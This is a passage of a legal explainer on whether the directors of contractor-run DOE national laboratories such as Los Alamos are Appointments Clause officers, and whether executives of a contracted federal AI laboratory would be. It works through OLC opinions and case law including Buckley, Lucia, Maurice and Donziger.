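# Are the directors of contractor-run national laboratories officers of the United States, and would executives of a federal AI laboratory be?

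## What is a contractor-run national laboratory, and why ask whether its director is a federal officer?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which do research for the government in fields from particle physics to nuclear weapons. The government funds and generally owns them, but companies and universities run all but one under contract. The contractor employs the staff, including the director.

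That arrangement may violate the Appointments Clause (Article II, section 2, clause 2 of the Constitution), which lets only the President, a court or the head of a department appoint an "Officer of the United States". The term roughly means someone who holds a lasting federal position with significant legal power. No such official or court appoints the directors of contractor-run laboratories, so if a directorship is a federal office, the way contractors fill it is unconstitutional. The usual defence is that a director holds a position under a contract, not an office.

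The strength of that defence also matters for new laboratories. Congress could use the same kind of contract for a federal laboratory that builds advanced AI. Executives there might approve a training run, the very large computation that produces an AI model, or decide whether to release the finished model to outside users. The contract argument would then have to cover those executives too.

### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

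Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico began in 1943 as a research site of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic weapons. It is still a weapons laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE in charge of the nuclear stockpile, says in *Los Alamos National Laboratory* that the laboratory is responsible for the safety and reliability of the nuclear explosives package in nuclear weapons. The site covers almost 40 square miles of DOE property and has 13 nuclear facilities, according to the laboratory's *About the Lab*. In fiscal year 2025 the laboratory had a budget of $5.28 billion and 16,487 regular employees, according to its *2025 economic impact report* (2026). Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a watchdog group, puts the budget request for fiscal year 2027 at about $7 billion, 86 percent of it for nuclear weapons.

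Most of the people who work at Los Alamos are employed by a company, Triad National Security, LLC. Triad is made up of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that helps run several other national laboratories. Thom Mason, a physicist, heads Los Alamos. His official profile, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Thomas (Thom) Mason*, lists him as both director of the laboratory and president and chief executive of Triad. He took up both posts in November 2018, according to a biography from NC State (2019). The contract may give DOE some say over the choice, but no President, court or department head appointed him.

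Lawyers and officials call this kind of agreement a management-and-operating (M&O) contract. The model dates from the Second World War, when the Army needed to recruit leading scientists quickly, and Congress kept it in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps controls over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations.

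Under Triad's "cost-plus" contract, the government also reimburses the cost of running the laboratory and pays the company a fee on top. Part of the fee can depend on performance, so NNSA grades its contractors every year. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Triad, for example, assesses the company's work from October 2024 through September 2025 against criteria NNSA set under the contract. The federal staff who supervise the contractors are far fewer than the contractors' own employees, who number about 65,500 across the weapons complex for NNSA's M&O contractors, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

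M&O contracts run for a fixed period, often five years at first, but the Department of Energy tends to extend them. NNSA awarded Triad its contract in June 2018 and has since extended it to 31 October 2028. Stanford University's contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory dates from 1962. Fermilab's newest contract, from 2024, could run until the end of 2044 if the contractor earns every extension. These dates come from the department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026), current on 7 July 2026. A week later, Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* that Argonne's contractor of 20 years would stay for five more from 1 October. The Secretary of Energy decides case by case whether to extend a contract or open it to competition.

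The same list has 16 contractor-run national laboratories, while the Albuquerque Journal's *Three takeaways from the Los Alamos National Laboratory 'State of Lab'* counts 17 laboratories under DOE. The 17th is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. So DOE can run a laboratory with its own staff, and it chooses to use contractors for the others.

### The Appointments Clause

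By default, the President nominates each officer, the Senate confirms the nominee, and the President makes the appointment. For "inferior" officers, Congress may instead pass a law giving the appointment to the President alone, a court, or the head of a department, but not to a private company. A department head is a cabinet secretary or the leadership of a freestanding agency, and the chief of a bureau inside a department does not usually count.

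The list is short partly to balance power and partly to make clear who is to blame for a bad appointment. *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, draws both reasons from Supreme Court decisions. Because the President chooses the most senior officers, Congress cannot fill the executive branch with its own people, and because the Senate must confirm them, the President cannot easily abuse the power. The public also knows whom to hold responsible. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* that the blame for a bad nomination "would fall upon the president singly and absolutely". A company that picks a poor laboratory director answers to its owners and to DOE as its customer, but voters have no direct control over the company or its choice.

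Officers fall into two classes, principal and inferior. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, always need Senate confirmation. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court described inferior officers as those whose work a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises at some level. The importance of an officer's work does not decide which class the officer belongs to. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel of medical experts whose recommendations oblige health insurers to pay for certain kinds of preventive care. The Court held that the panel's members were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will and could review and block their recommendations.

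If a laboratory director were an officer, the director would probably be an inferior one, because DOE's Senate-confirmed leaders oversee the laboratory's work. Congress could then give the Secretary of Energy the power to appoint the director. The Secretary could not delegate that power to a lower official, according to a footnote in *Braidwood*, but other people can do much of the searching and vetting. In *United States v. Hartwell* (1867), the Court accepted the appointment of a Treasury clerk whom an assistant treasurer had picked and the Secretary had approved. On that reasoning, a contractor could perhaps keep proposing candidates, as long as a statute gave the Secretary the power to appoint and the Secretary made the final decision.

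Most people who work for the federal government are not officers of either class. They are employees, and the clause does not apply to them. Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices* points out that "employee" in this area of law means a subordinate federal official appointed by someone outside the constitutional list, rather than anyone who has a contract with an employer. Mason's employment by Triad therefore does not make him an "employee" in the constitutional sense, and on the contract argument he is not in the federal service at all.

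### The tests from *Buckley* and *Lucia*

The modern test for who is an officer starts with *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen some of the commission's members. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer. The Court counted making rules, deciding which candidates could receive public funds and suing people who broke election law as significant authority, but not collecting information or investigating.

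*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned the administrative law judges who hear cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The Supreme Court described an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. The judges met both conditions because a statute set out their duties, salary and means of appointment, and they ran hearings with nearly all the powers of a federal trial judge, even though the Commission could review their decisions.

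A position is continuing if its duties last. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879) the Court decided that a surgeon who examined pensioners only when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him was not an officer, because his duties were "occasional and intermittent". A laboratory directorship, by contrast, looks continuing. Mason is the 12th director of Los Alamos since 1943, so the job has outlasted many holders and would presumably outlast Triad's contract. DOE's Office of Science describes the work under M&O contracts as "of a long-term and continuing nature".

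Significant authority is harder to judge, because the Supreme Court has never defined its exact limits. The Congressional Research Service identifies three kinds in the case law, which are making rules, enforcing the law and presiding over contested hearings, but says the list is incomplete. Whether the power to sign contracts or award grants for the government counts is an open question. Under *Lucia*, an official can qualify without having the final say. The Justice Department has said that purely internal tasks, such as mail operations and building security, do not count. Managing a laboratory is partly like running a large building, but a weapons laboratory also gives the government judgements that few other people could make, so it is not obvious whether the director's job carries significant authority.

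### If the appointment is defective

A person harmed by an official's decision can challenge the official's appointment in court, and courts have sometimes undone the decision as a result. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard had appealed a criminal conviction to a military court, where two of the three judges on the panel had not been validly appointed. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but let the conviction stand, reasoning that the acts of someone who appears to hold an office are valid even if the appointment later proves faulty. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that someone who makes a timely challenge to the appointment of the officer judging his case is entitled to relief, and it ordered a new hearing before a properly appointed panel.

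The Court went a little further in *Lucia*. An SEC judge had ruled against Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, and his company, and they had challenged the judge's appointment before the agency and on appeal. The Court ordered a new hearing before a different judge. Even if the first judge had since been validly appointed, the Court said, that judge could not be expected to consider the matter afresh. The ruling covered only that case, but agencies across the government responded to it. The Justice Department reportedly advised department heads to ratify the appointments of their existing judges, which generally cures the problem for future decisions but may not protect past ones.

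Neither case is a close match for a laboratory director, who does not decide legal cases. A challenger would have to show a concrete injury from something the director did with federal power. Such an injury can occur outside a courtroom or hearing, as in *Braidwood*, where one challenger was an employer that provided health insurance and objected to what the experts' recommendations required it to cover. But it is much easier to identify someone harmed by an SEC ruling than someone injured by a decision about weapons research.

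If someone did win such a case, *Buckley* may be the better guide to what would follow. There the Court left the election commission's past acts in force, barred it from using most of its powers in future, and delayed the judgment for 30 days so that Congress could repair the law. The doctrine behind that leniency rests on a fear of chaos if every past decision of a badly appointed official were open to attack, and a court would have the same worry about decades of laboratory decisions. But that worry might not be enough to protect those decisions, because in *Ryder* the Court confined the lenient approach to the facts of *Buckley*, where the challengers had asked only for a ruling about the commission's powers and got it.

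The Constitution attaches other consequences to office. Article VI requires executive officers to swear or affirm that they will support the Constitution. Under Article II, the President commissions all officers of the United States, and Congress can impeach civil officers and remove them for treason, bribery or "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". If directors are officers, the House of Representatives could presumably impeach one; otherwise Congress has to act through DOE, the budget and the contract.

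### The Office of Legal Counsel

Much of the detailed reasoning about who counts as an officer comes from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small group of lawyers in the Justice Department. Federal law makes the Attorney General the legal adviser to the President and the heads of departments, and OLC writes many of the formal opinions. OLC considers these opinions binding on the executive branch, but they do not bind Congress or the courts.

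OLC has written two long opinions on the meaning of "officer". In the first, from 2007, it rejected the view that a contract is enough to take a position outside the Appointments Clause. The second is from January 2025. DOE would have to take an adverse OLC opinion about laboratory directors seriously even if nobody had sued. A favourable opinion would give DOE a reason to carry on as before, but a judge could still reject it.

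### The "contract, not office" argument

The case for leaving the directors as they are can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Appointments Clause covers only people who hold a federal office, and there is no office unless a law establishes one.
2. A directorship exists because DOE signed a contract with a company and the company hired someone to do the job. No law establishes it.
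3. The company is private, so its employees do not belong to the government by some other route.
4. A director has no significant authority of his or her own under federal law, because DOE officials keep the decisions that bind the government or the public.
5. Therefore a laboratory director is not an officer of the United States, and a company may choose one.

If an office must be established by law, and a contract cannot establish one, then a laboratory director is not an officer, however much power the director has. That is a large claim, since it would seem to let Congress take almost any federal job outside the Appointments Clause by hiring a company to do it. A critic can also point out that the 1946 Act authorised management contracts, so every directorship rests indirectly on a statute. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether a challenge under the clause fails when no statute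 creates the position. If significant authority is enough by itself to make someone an officer, as the wording of *Buckley* suggests, the defence depends on the fourth premise and on what laboratory directors actually have the power to do.

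## What does the 2007 Justice Department opinion say about contractors?

*Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), a memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to the general counsels of the executive branch, concludes that a contractor can hold a federal office if the position is continuing and carries governmental power. It also explains why most contractors hold no office, and that explanation might apply to laboratory directors.

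OLC left the status of most existing positions open. It discussed a few, such as the independent counsels who once investigated senior officials, but wrote that it did not mean to call any existing position into question. It did not mention the national laboratories, so applying the opinion to their directors requires reasoning from its general principles.

### The two elements of an office

According to OLC, a position is a federal office if it is "continuing" and legal authority gives it part of the federal government's sovereign power. Anyone who fills such a position needs a constitutional appointment, whatever Congress or an agency calls the job. OLC read the phrase "significant authority" in *Buckley* as shorthand for these two elements together.

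OLC calls the first element delegated sovereign authority, meaning power that the government lawfully confers "to bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit". Making arrests, imposing penalties and issuing regulations are plain examples. OLC also counted some less obvious powers, including authority over government contracts and authority to pay out government money, grant licences and set rules for public use of government property.

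Some items on that list sound like laboratory management. But OLC also accepted that some work on government property may be "proprietary", meaning what any owner does with land or buildings, and that such work may not involve sovereign power.

In 2007 OLC concluded that an officer need not be a federal employee, and it called its contrary 1996 position an error. In the 1790s the government did not pay most federal officers, who lived on fees from the people who dealt with them. Many consuls, for example, charged American citizens two dollars to authenticate a deposition. If those people were officers, the fact that Thom Mason is not on the federal payroll does not settle whether he is one.

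### Why most contractors hold no office

OLC agreed that contractors are not generally officers. Its reason was that the typical contractor sells the government goods or services and has no governmental power. It wrote that contractor status "does not per se provide an exemption from the Appointments Clause".

OLC's fullest early source for this was an 1822 opinion by the justices of Maine's highest court. They thought that a man who protected timber on the state's public lands did not hold an office under the state constitution. They wrote that an office carries a legal power that binds the rights of other people. The timber agent only looked after the land under the governor's rules, and his duties were much like those of the state printer or a builder hired by the state to put up a prison.

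The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Hall v. Wisconsin* (1880). Wisconsin had hired several "commissioners" to carry out a survey, and the Constitution protected them against interference by the state only if they had a contract rather than an office. The Court decided that they had a contract. It compared the commissioners to people who repair public buildings or supply officials with fuel and stationery, and found that they held no share of the state's sovereignty.

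In 1806 the House debated whether government contractors were officers. The Constitution bars anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress, and Representative John Randolph proposed that the House treat contractors as officers for that purpose. The House rejected the resolution by a large majority. Representative Findley said that a man who supplied flour to the army or quills to the House had only promised to perform certain duties, whereas an officer had "some power, to be exercised on behalf of the Government". Representative Eppes admitted that a mail carrier came close to being an officer, since he took an oath and the law fixed his duties, but did not think he held an office.

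The debate is good evidence about suppliers but weaker evidence about anyone with real power under a contract, because the speakers assumed that contractors had none. Representative Kelly said, "A contractor receives no authority from Government." If that is why contractors are not officers, the reason does not apply to a contractor who does receive such authority.

OLC left most contractors out for a related reason. Some help with governmental work, but their work product usually has no legal effect until an official adopts it. For example, a consultant may draft a regulation, but the draft isn't binding.

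OLC concluded that in the rare case where a contractor holds sovereign authority on a continuing basis, he holds an office and the Appointments Clause applies. The only court decision it cited directly for this was *United States v. Maurice* (1823), about an Army agent whose appointment was invalid. It also quoted an Attorney General who wrote in 1918 that "the inquiry must always be into the nature of the service to be rendered". That is little legal support, but the conclusion follows from OLC's reason for excusing ordinary contractors.

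The legal form of an arrangement can still matter. In 2003 President George W. Bush signed a bill for a private corporation to run a fellowship programme with federal money, and he told the department concerned to treat the money as a grant to the corporation. OLC described this as a way to avoid an Appointments Clause problem, presumably because a corporation that spends its own grant is not paying out public funds for the government. This approach looks harder to apply to Triad, which runs a government-owned site and recovers its costs from the government.

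### What makes a position continuing

A position is an office only if it carries power and is continuing. OLC relied mainly on three 19th-century Supreme Court decisions to show what "continuing" means.

The clerk in *Hartwell* worked for the assistant treasurer in Boston and was prosecuted under an embezzlement law that covered public officers. The Court held that he was a public officer because the law fixed his pay, his duties were permanent, and he would have kept his job even if his superior had left. It contrasted his position with a government contract, which it described as "necessarily limited in its duration and specific in its objects".

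The pension surgeon in *Germaine* worked only occasionally and earned a fee for each examination. The Court considered him no more an officer than a man who supplied the pension agencies with coal.

*Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890) concerned someone with more power. When an importer disputed customs officials' valuation of his goods, the collector of customs chose an experienced merchant to help reappraise them. If the merchant and his fellow appraiser agreed, their valuation was final, so the merchant could help set what the importer owed. The Court still held that he was not an officer, because the collector had picked him for one case and he had no duties beyond it.

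From these and older authorities OLC drew two rules. A permanent position is always continuing, and a position is permanent if it has no time limit and does not end when its holder completes a particular task. The holder need not be busy: a judge with few cases still has an office. For a temporary position, the answer depends on three factors:

- The position should not be personal, so its duties should carry on when one holder replaces another.
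- It should not be transient. The longer it lasts, or is likely to last, the more it looks like an office.
- Its duties should be more than incidental to the regular operations of government.

A position can be an office even if it has a known end date. In 1871 Congress created a commission for the centennial exhibition of 1876. Its members were unpaid, and it was to last only until the exhibition closed. The Attorney General and the Supreme Court of Rhode Island each concluded that a commissioner held a federal office, although they were applying other clauses of the Constitution. OLC found nothing that had called those conclusions into question, and it took them as confirmation that some temporary positions are offices.

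The factor about incidental duties has little to do with how long a position lasts. OLC included it partly to stop Congress from evading the Appointments Clause. OLC thought that the post of Attorney General would presumably still be an office even if it expired every year and Congress renewed it each time.

### Is a laboratory directorship continuing?

OLC cited continuance as another reason ordinary contractors are not officers. Contracts tend to be short and specific, and early contracts to carry the mail could last only a year. A defender of the present system might make the same point about Triad's contract, which also has an end date.

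But the directorship has already outlasted many directors, and if Triad lost the contract, the next company would have to provide its own director. On that view, the directorship is permanent and there is no need to apply OLC's three factors.

The defender could reply that each contract creates a new and temporary directorship. Such a directorship would probably also count as continuing. It is neither personal nor transient, since the duties pass from one director to the next and Mason has held the post for eight years. It is also hard to call the work incidental at a laboratory that looks after nuclear weapons, though this argument is weaker for a particle physics laboratory.

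It helps the defence that the clerk in *Hartwell* would have kept his job if his superior had left, whereas Mason, who leads the laboratory as president of Triad, would probably lose the directorship if Triad lost the contract. But losing the contract would end only Mason's time in the post, and the duties would pass to someone else.

OLC's example of the Attorney General shows why "contracts are temporary" is a weak answer. If a post that expires every year can be an office, a ten-year contract is unlikely to make the post under it too brief. The cases differ in that the Attorney General has been an officer since 1789, so an annual expiry date would look like a trick, while the government has used contractors to run laboratories since the Second World War. OLC's *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) kept the three factors as "guideposts" but gave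 weight to whether officers have historically done the work and whether one post holds the same duties in a largely unbroken chain. The first consideration may help directors, but the second does not.

Most of the contractors OLC discussed in the 2007 opinion had dealt with the government themselves, as the timber agent and the surveyors did. A laboratory director works for a company that holds the contract, and OLC did not say whether that difference matters. Its reasoning suggests that it should not matter much, because the question is what power the position carries and how long the position lasts.

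### Private lawyers as officers

In *United States v. Donziger* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied OLC's three factors to people from the private sector. Steven Donziger, a New York lawyer, had obtained a judgment of about $8.6 billion against Chevron in Ecuador. A federal court in New York found in 2014 that he had used fraud to get it, and later ordered him to hand over his electronic devices for inspection. He refused and also disobeyed other orders.

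In July 2019 the court began criminal contempt proceedings against Donziger. The US Attorney in Manhattan declined to prosecute, citing a lack of resources, so the judge appointed three private lawyers as special prosecutors under a federal rule of criminal procedure. A different judge found Donziger guilty and sentenced him to six months in prison.

Donziger argued that the special prosecutors were officers and that no senior official had supervised them. The Justice Department replied that they were not officers. Nobody disputed that prosecutors have significant authority, so the Second Circuit had to decide only whether their position was continuing. It applied the three factors from OLC's 2007 opinion and found that the position met them all, because the judge could have replaced the lawyers without ending the prosecution, they had already served for nearly three years, and prosecution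 is a core power of government.

The special prosecutors were therefore officers, even though their job would end with the case. The court compared them to the independent counsel in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), whom the Supreme Court had treated as an officer although the post was temporary. It distinguished the prosecutors from the surgeon in *Germaine* and the merchant in *Auffmordt*, whose tasks were short and narrow.

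Donziger still lost. Two of the three judges held that the Attorney General had the legal power to supervise and remove the special prosecutors, and that it did not matter whether he had used it. They did not settle whether a rule of procedure could authorise a court to appoint such officers, because they thought Donziger had raised that objection too late and any error was not obvious.

Judge Steven Menashi dissented. He agreed that the special prosecutors were officers but would have held their appointments void because Congress had never passed a law letting the court make them. A similar objection would be even harder to answer if a laboratory director were an officer, because Congress cannot give a private company the power to appoint officers.

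Donziger then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Department of Justice still maintained in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2023) that the prosecutors were not officers, because they had served in a single case. It cited an 1826 Attorney General's opinion that hiring a lawyer for a given case is a contract, not an appointment to office. The Court refused to hear the case in March 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented in *Donziger v. United States* (2023). He objected mainly that a court had started its own prosecution, but he also found the government's theory "hard to square" with *Morrison*. His dissent is not binding, and the Court's refusal does not mean it agreed with the lower court judges.

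*Donziger* makes it difficult to argue that someone from the private sector cannot be an officer. The Second Circuit also distinguished contracts from offices, saying that duties under a contract belong to a particular individual, "who cannot simply be replaced by another". Laboratory duties continue when the government replaces a contractor or the contractor replaces a director, so by that test these positions look more like offices. However, a federal judge had appointed the special prosecutors in *Donziger* directly and given them the powers of a government prosecutor. A laboratory director gets the job from a company, and whether the director has any comparable power is the question in dispute.

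In a more recent ruling, the Eleventh Circuit (2026) found that a whistleblower suing under the False Claims Act does not have a continuing position. The Act, a law against defrauding the government, lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. The trial judge had found that it creates a permanent "office of relator" whether or not anyone occupies it, according to Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer*. The appeals court disagreed on 1 September, looking instead at the individual whistleblower's position. Because that position was not continuing, the court did not decide whether it carries significant authority, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains.

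OLC reached the same conclusion about these whistleblowers in 2007, but the reasons do not carry over to laboratory directors. A laboratory replaces a director who resigns. The Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act* notes that nobody replaces a whistleblower who drops out, and that he earns a single payment at the end instead of a salary.

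### Which contract argument survives

Under OLC's 2007 reasoning, directors could be officers even though they work under contracts that will expire. The argument that they are not officers could still succeed if it rests on their lack of power, because they supply scientific and managerial services while DOE officials make every decision that binds the government or the public.

That would be hard to prove, and DOE's right to overrule a director would not be enough. OLC cited junior revenue officers in the 1790s, who made classification decisions that a taxpayer could appeal twice, the second time to the Secretary of the Treasury. They were still officers, because their decisions bound the taxpayer unless someone changed them. A director whose decisions took legal effect at once, with DOE able to step in only afterwards, would be in a similar position. If the decisions had no legal force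 until a DOE official approved them, the director would only be assisting that official.

The test is easier to pass in another respect, because OLC was concerned with legal power, not influence. It had advised in 2002 that the President could give advisers substantial practical authority to develop policy across agencies, as long as they had no legal power over any agency. By the same logic, a director would not become an officer just because DOE always accepted his recommendations. A critic could fairly object that an official who lacks the expertise to disagree is not really making the decision. The opinion has no good answer except that a properly appointed person has signed the decision and can be blamed for it.

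*Shelby v. Alcorn* (1858), a Mississippi case that OLC quoted with approval, gives the defence some further support. The court said that a continuing duty is an office if it is "defined by rules prescribed by law and not by contract". A laboratory director's duties come largely from a contract, so on a literal reading the directorship is not an office. But OLC cannot have meant that contractual duties never amount to an office, since it also wrote that Congress could not escape the Appointments Clause by authorising a contract for someone to supervise the Justice Department.

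## What does "established by law" mean, and is it a separate test?

The contract argument starts from the premise that a federal office exists only if a law establishes it. This premise comes from the Appointments Clause, which names ambassadors, consuls and Supreme Court judges, then adds "all other Officers of the United States" whose appointments the Constitution does not provide for elsewhere, "and which shall be established by Law".

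Lawyers use "established by law" in two ways. As a rule about creating offices, it means that only Congress can create most federal offices, so anyone who exercises federal power without holding a lawfully created office is acting unlawfully. As a definition, it means that a post is an office only if a statute creates it, so the Appointments Clause does not limit who may choose the holder of a post that no statute created.

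The defence of contractor-hired directors depends on reading "established by law" as part of the definition of an office. If the phrase is instead a rule about how offices must be created, a director with significant federal power would be harder to defend, because there would be no lawful office for that power to belong to.

### Where the phrase came from

E. Garrett West's *Congressional Power over Office Creation* (2018) traces "established by law" through the Constitutional Convention of 1787. An early draft let the President appoint officers and did not mention legislation. James Madison wanted to make clear that Congress had to create an office before the President could fill it. The Convention accepted wording to that effect in August, a committee dropped it in September, and Elbridge Gerry twice failed to restore it. The Convention added the present phrase on 15 September, during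 its final review.

Delegates who opposed the earlier versions called them unnecessary. None is recorded as wanting the British system, in which the king both created and filled offices. On West's account, the argument was about who could create offices, which fits the creation rule much better than the definition.

Early practice mostly fits it too. George Washington was in touch with Alexander Hamilton from early in his presidency but nominated him to run the Treasury only after Congress had created the post. Senator William Maclay thought the President and Senate could create the foreign affairs post, leaving the House to vote on the salary, but the Senate did not accept his view.

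Durling and West (2019), in *Appointments Without Law*, argue that "established by law" applies only to the "other" officers. On their reading, ambassadors, consuls and Supreme Court justices need no statute because their offices come from the Constitution itself or from the law of nations. Presidents have long appointed diplomats on that basis. The same logic would let a President and Senate add a tenth justice without changing the law, although they accept that a strong political convention stands in the way. A laboratory director would be among the "other" officers, and Durling and West say Congress has to create those posts by statute.

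### *United States v. Maurice*

Chief Justice John Marshall considered both readings in *United States v. Maurice* (1823), which he heard as a circuit judge in Virginia. Congress had authorised the President to have fortifications built. The Secretary of War then appointed James Maurice as an "agent of fortifications", who paid out money and made contracts for their construction. Maurice had given a bond, a promise to pay if he failed in his duties. The government sued on the bond, alleging that he had not paid out public money he held.

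Maurice replied that the bond was void because his office did not legally exist. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, he pointed out that the President had not nominated him, the Senate had not confirmed him, and the fortifications statute did not mention an agent.

Marshall conceded that the clause was ambiguous. "Established by law" might require a law to create every office, or it might only limit the clause to offices that a law had created. Under the second reading, the executive could create and fill any office that Congress had left out. West points out that this would have given the executive even more freedom than the British system did. Marshall rejected this reading because the Constitution "seems to have arranged the creation of office among legislative powers". The contract argument essentially needs the reading he rejected.

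Marshall then had to decide whether a law had established this office. The statute did not mention it, but Army regulations provided for agents of fortifications and set out their duties, and Congress had referred to those regulations in its own acts. He found that sufficient, at least for a suit on the bond. The post also existed independently of whoever held it. Under the regulations printed in 1821, the officer superintending a site that had no agent had to do the agent's work himself, for extra pay of up to two dollars a day.

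Marshall distinguished this position from a contract, writing that "it does not follow that every employment is an office" (quoted in a 1916 Michigan case, *Jones v. City of Battle Creek*). A person who agrees by contract to perform a service is not an officer. A person is an officer if the duties are set by the government rather than by a contract and continue when someone else takes over. Maurice's duties were of that kind, so the Secretary's appointment of him was unconstitutional. Maurice still had to account for the money, because Marshall reasoned that anyone who receives public funds by mistake must return them and that the government could use the bond to make Maurice do so.

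Marshall's reasoning partly helps the defence, because he treated duties set by a contract as a sign that a job is not an office. District Judge Hopkinson wrote similarly in 1835 that agents whom the Secretary of the Navy engaged under a general authority were not officers of the United States, and that their duties and pay depended on their agreement with him. But Marshall also treated duties that pass from one person to the next as a sign of an office, and he did not have to decide whether a job with such duties is an office when a contract defines them.

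Marshall also recognised that the government might make "a contract to perform the duties of" an established office, but he regarded such a contract as an irregular appointment, which would violate the clause. The Department of Energy could answer that his objection concerns offices that already exist, and that no law has ever created an office of laboratory director for a contractor to take over.

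### Could Congress hire an Attorney General by contract?

The Office of Legal Counsel rejected much of that answer in 2007. It listed five features that offices often have but do not need: the method of appointment, establishment by law, an oath, pay and a formal commission. It agreed that the Constitution gives Congress ultimate control over the creation of most offices, and that an office will ordinarily be based on a statute or on action taken under one. But it refused to make a position's status depend on whether Congress had formally created an "office".

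OLC reasoned from a hypothetical in which Congress authorised a contract for the supervision of the Justice Department and no statute created an office of Attorney General. If "established by law" were a definition, the contractor would not be an officer, and a company could choose the person in charge of federal prosecutions. OLC called this an "artifice" that would not work. In its view, the phrase adds nothing to the two elements of an office, sovereign power and continuance, as long as both come from law in some form.

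This is a good argument that a contract can sometimes create an officer, but it is less conclusive about laboratories. In OLC's example, the statute authorising the contract also delegates sovereign power and makes the position a lasting one. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 authorised management contracts, but the two sides dispute whether any law gives directors a share of sovereign power. OLC also warned that a contract does not become an office just because a law creates or regulates it.

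OLC wrote that any position with the two elements will have been created by law in some fashion, unless whoever created it had no power to do so. It did not explain how the clause applies to a position created without legal authority. That question reached the courts in 2025, in lawsuits about Elon Musk.

### The wording of *Freytag* and *Lucia*

The best authority for the definition is the Supreme Court's decision in *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), which held that special trial judges, who help the judges of the US Tax Court, were officers. The Court noted that their office was "established by Law" and that a statute specified their duties, salary and means of appointment. It contrasted them with special masters, whom federal courts bring in to help with particular cases and whose positions "are not established by law".

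If that is why special masters are not officers, a laboratory director might escape the clause for the same reason. But in the same sentence, the Court also noted that special masters work on a "temporary, episodic basis" and that no statute sets out their functions. It did not say which difference mattered most, or whether any of them would have been enough alone. A director who runs a laboratory for eight years is not much like a special master, because that work is neither temporary nor episodic.

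In *Lucia*, the Court said more explicitly that a person "must occupy a 'continuing' position established by law to qualify as an officer". It took "continuing" from *Germaine* but added "established by law" itself. Read literally, the sentence makes establishment by law a condition of being an officer.

The Congressional Research Service offers two readings of the Court's sentence in *Lucia*. The Court may have been stating a condition, in which case a challenge to someone whose post was not created by statute would fail at the start. Or it may only have been explaining why the SEC's judges resembled the special trial judges in *Freytag*. Everyone in *Lucia* agreed that the SEC's judges held an office established by law, so the Court did not need to decide what would follow if they had not. The sentence is therefore weak support for such a large exemption.

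The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave the phrase "established by law" little weight in January 2025. In a footnote, it called the phrase a "passing statement", referred readers to its earlier opinions and declined to discuss it further. OLC's restated test omits the phrase. It requires that a person hold a continuing position that is part of the federal government for constitutional purposes and exercise significant authority. OLC did not withdraw its example of the contracted-out Attorney General.

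At least one appeals court has also been sceptical. In *Tucker v. Commissioner* (2012), a case about positions in the Internal Revenue Service's Office of Appeals, the D.C. Circuit thought it would be "anomalous" if the clause did not apply to people with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created their positions. The court did not have to settle the point.

### How specific must the law be?

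Even if establishment by law is a separate test, laboratory directorships might meet it. Courts disagree about how closely a statute has to describe a position.

Some courts treat a position created by agency regulation as "established by law". In *Manis v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2024), a federal court in North Carolina considered the department's "Judicial Officer", who decides its internal appeals. Congress had not created the position but had authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to create it, and the court held that this was enough. A federal court in Alaska reached a similar result that year for a board set up by regulation, reasoning that proper regulations have the force of law. Appeals courts affirmed both decisions on other grounds. Marshall had accepted the Army regulations in *Maurice* in much the same way.

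Other courts require more. *Navarro v. U.S. Center for SafeSport* (2025) concerned a private body that handles abuse complaints in Olympic sports. A federal court in Virginia held that the seats on its board were not established by law, because the statute does not mention a board. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, heard argument in the appeal in December 2025. *Navarro* may be the most useful recent decision for the defence, since it involves a private organisation with a role under federal law.

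*United States v. Avalos* (2025) is less helpful here. The Ninth Circuit held that certain immigration officials who issue removal orders were not officers, partly because no statute set out their duties, pay or means of appointment. But the court also found that their duties were occasional, and any number of employees could perform them. A laboratory director works continuously, and each laboratory has only one at a time.

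Under the approach in *Navarro*, the 1946 Act's general permission to make contracts would probably not establish a directorship. The defence would then have to address the statutes that assign duties to the heads of some laboratories by title. Under the looser approach, a challenger could trace the director's position through the contract to the Act. That argument is weakest at the contract, which generally binds only its parties, whereas a regulation can bind everyone.

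This problem dates back to 1789, when Congress let the heads of departments appoint as many clerks as they found necessary. West suggests that this power might violate a strict reading of "established by law", since Congress had not fixed the number of posts, though he also offers two ways to justify the law. If it is doubtful that Congress established those clerkships, it is more doubtful that Congress established the directorship of Los Alamos by granting a general power to make contracts.

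### The special counsel ruling

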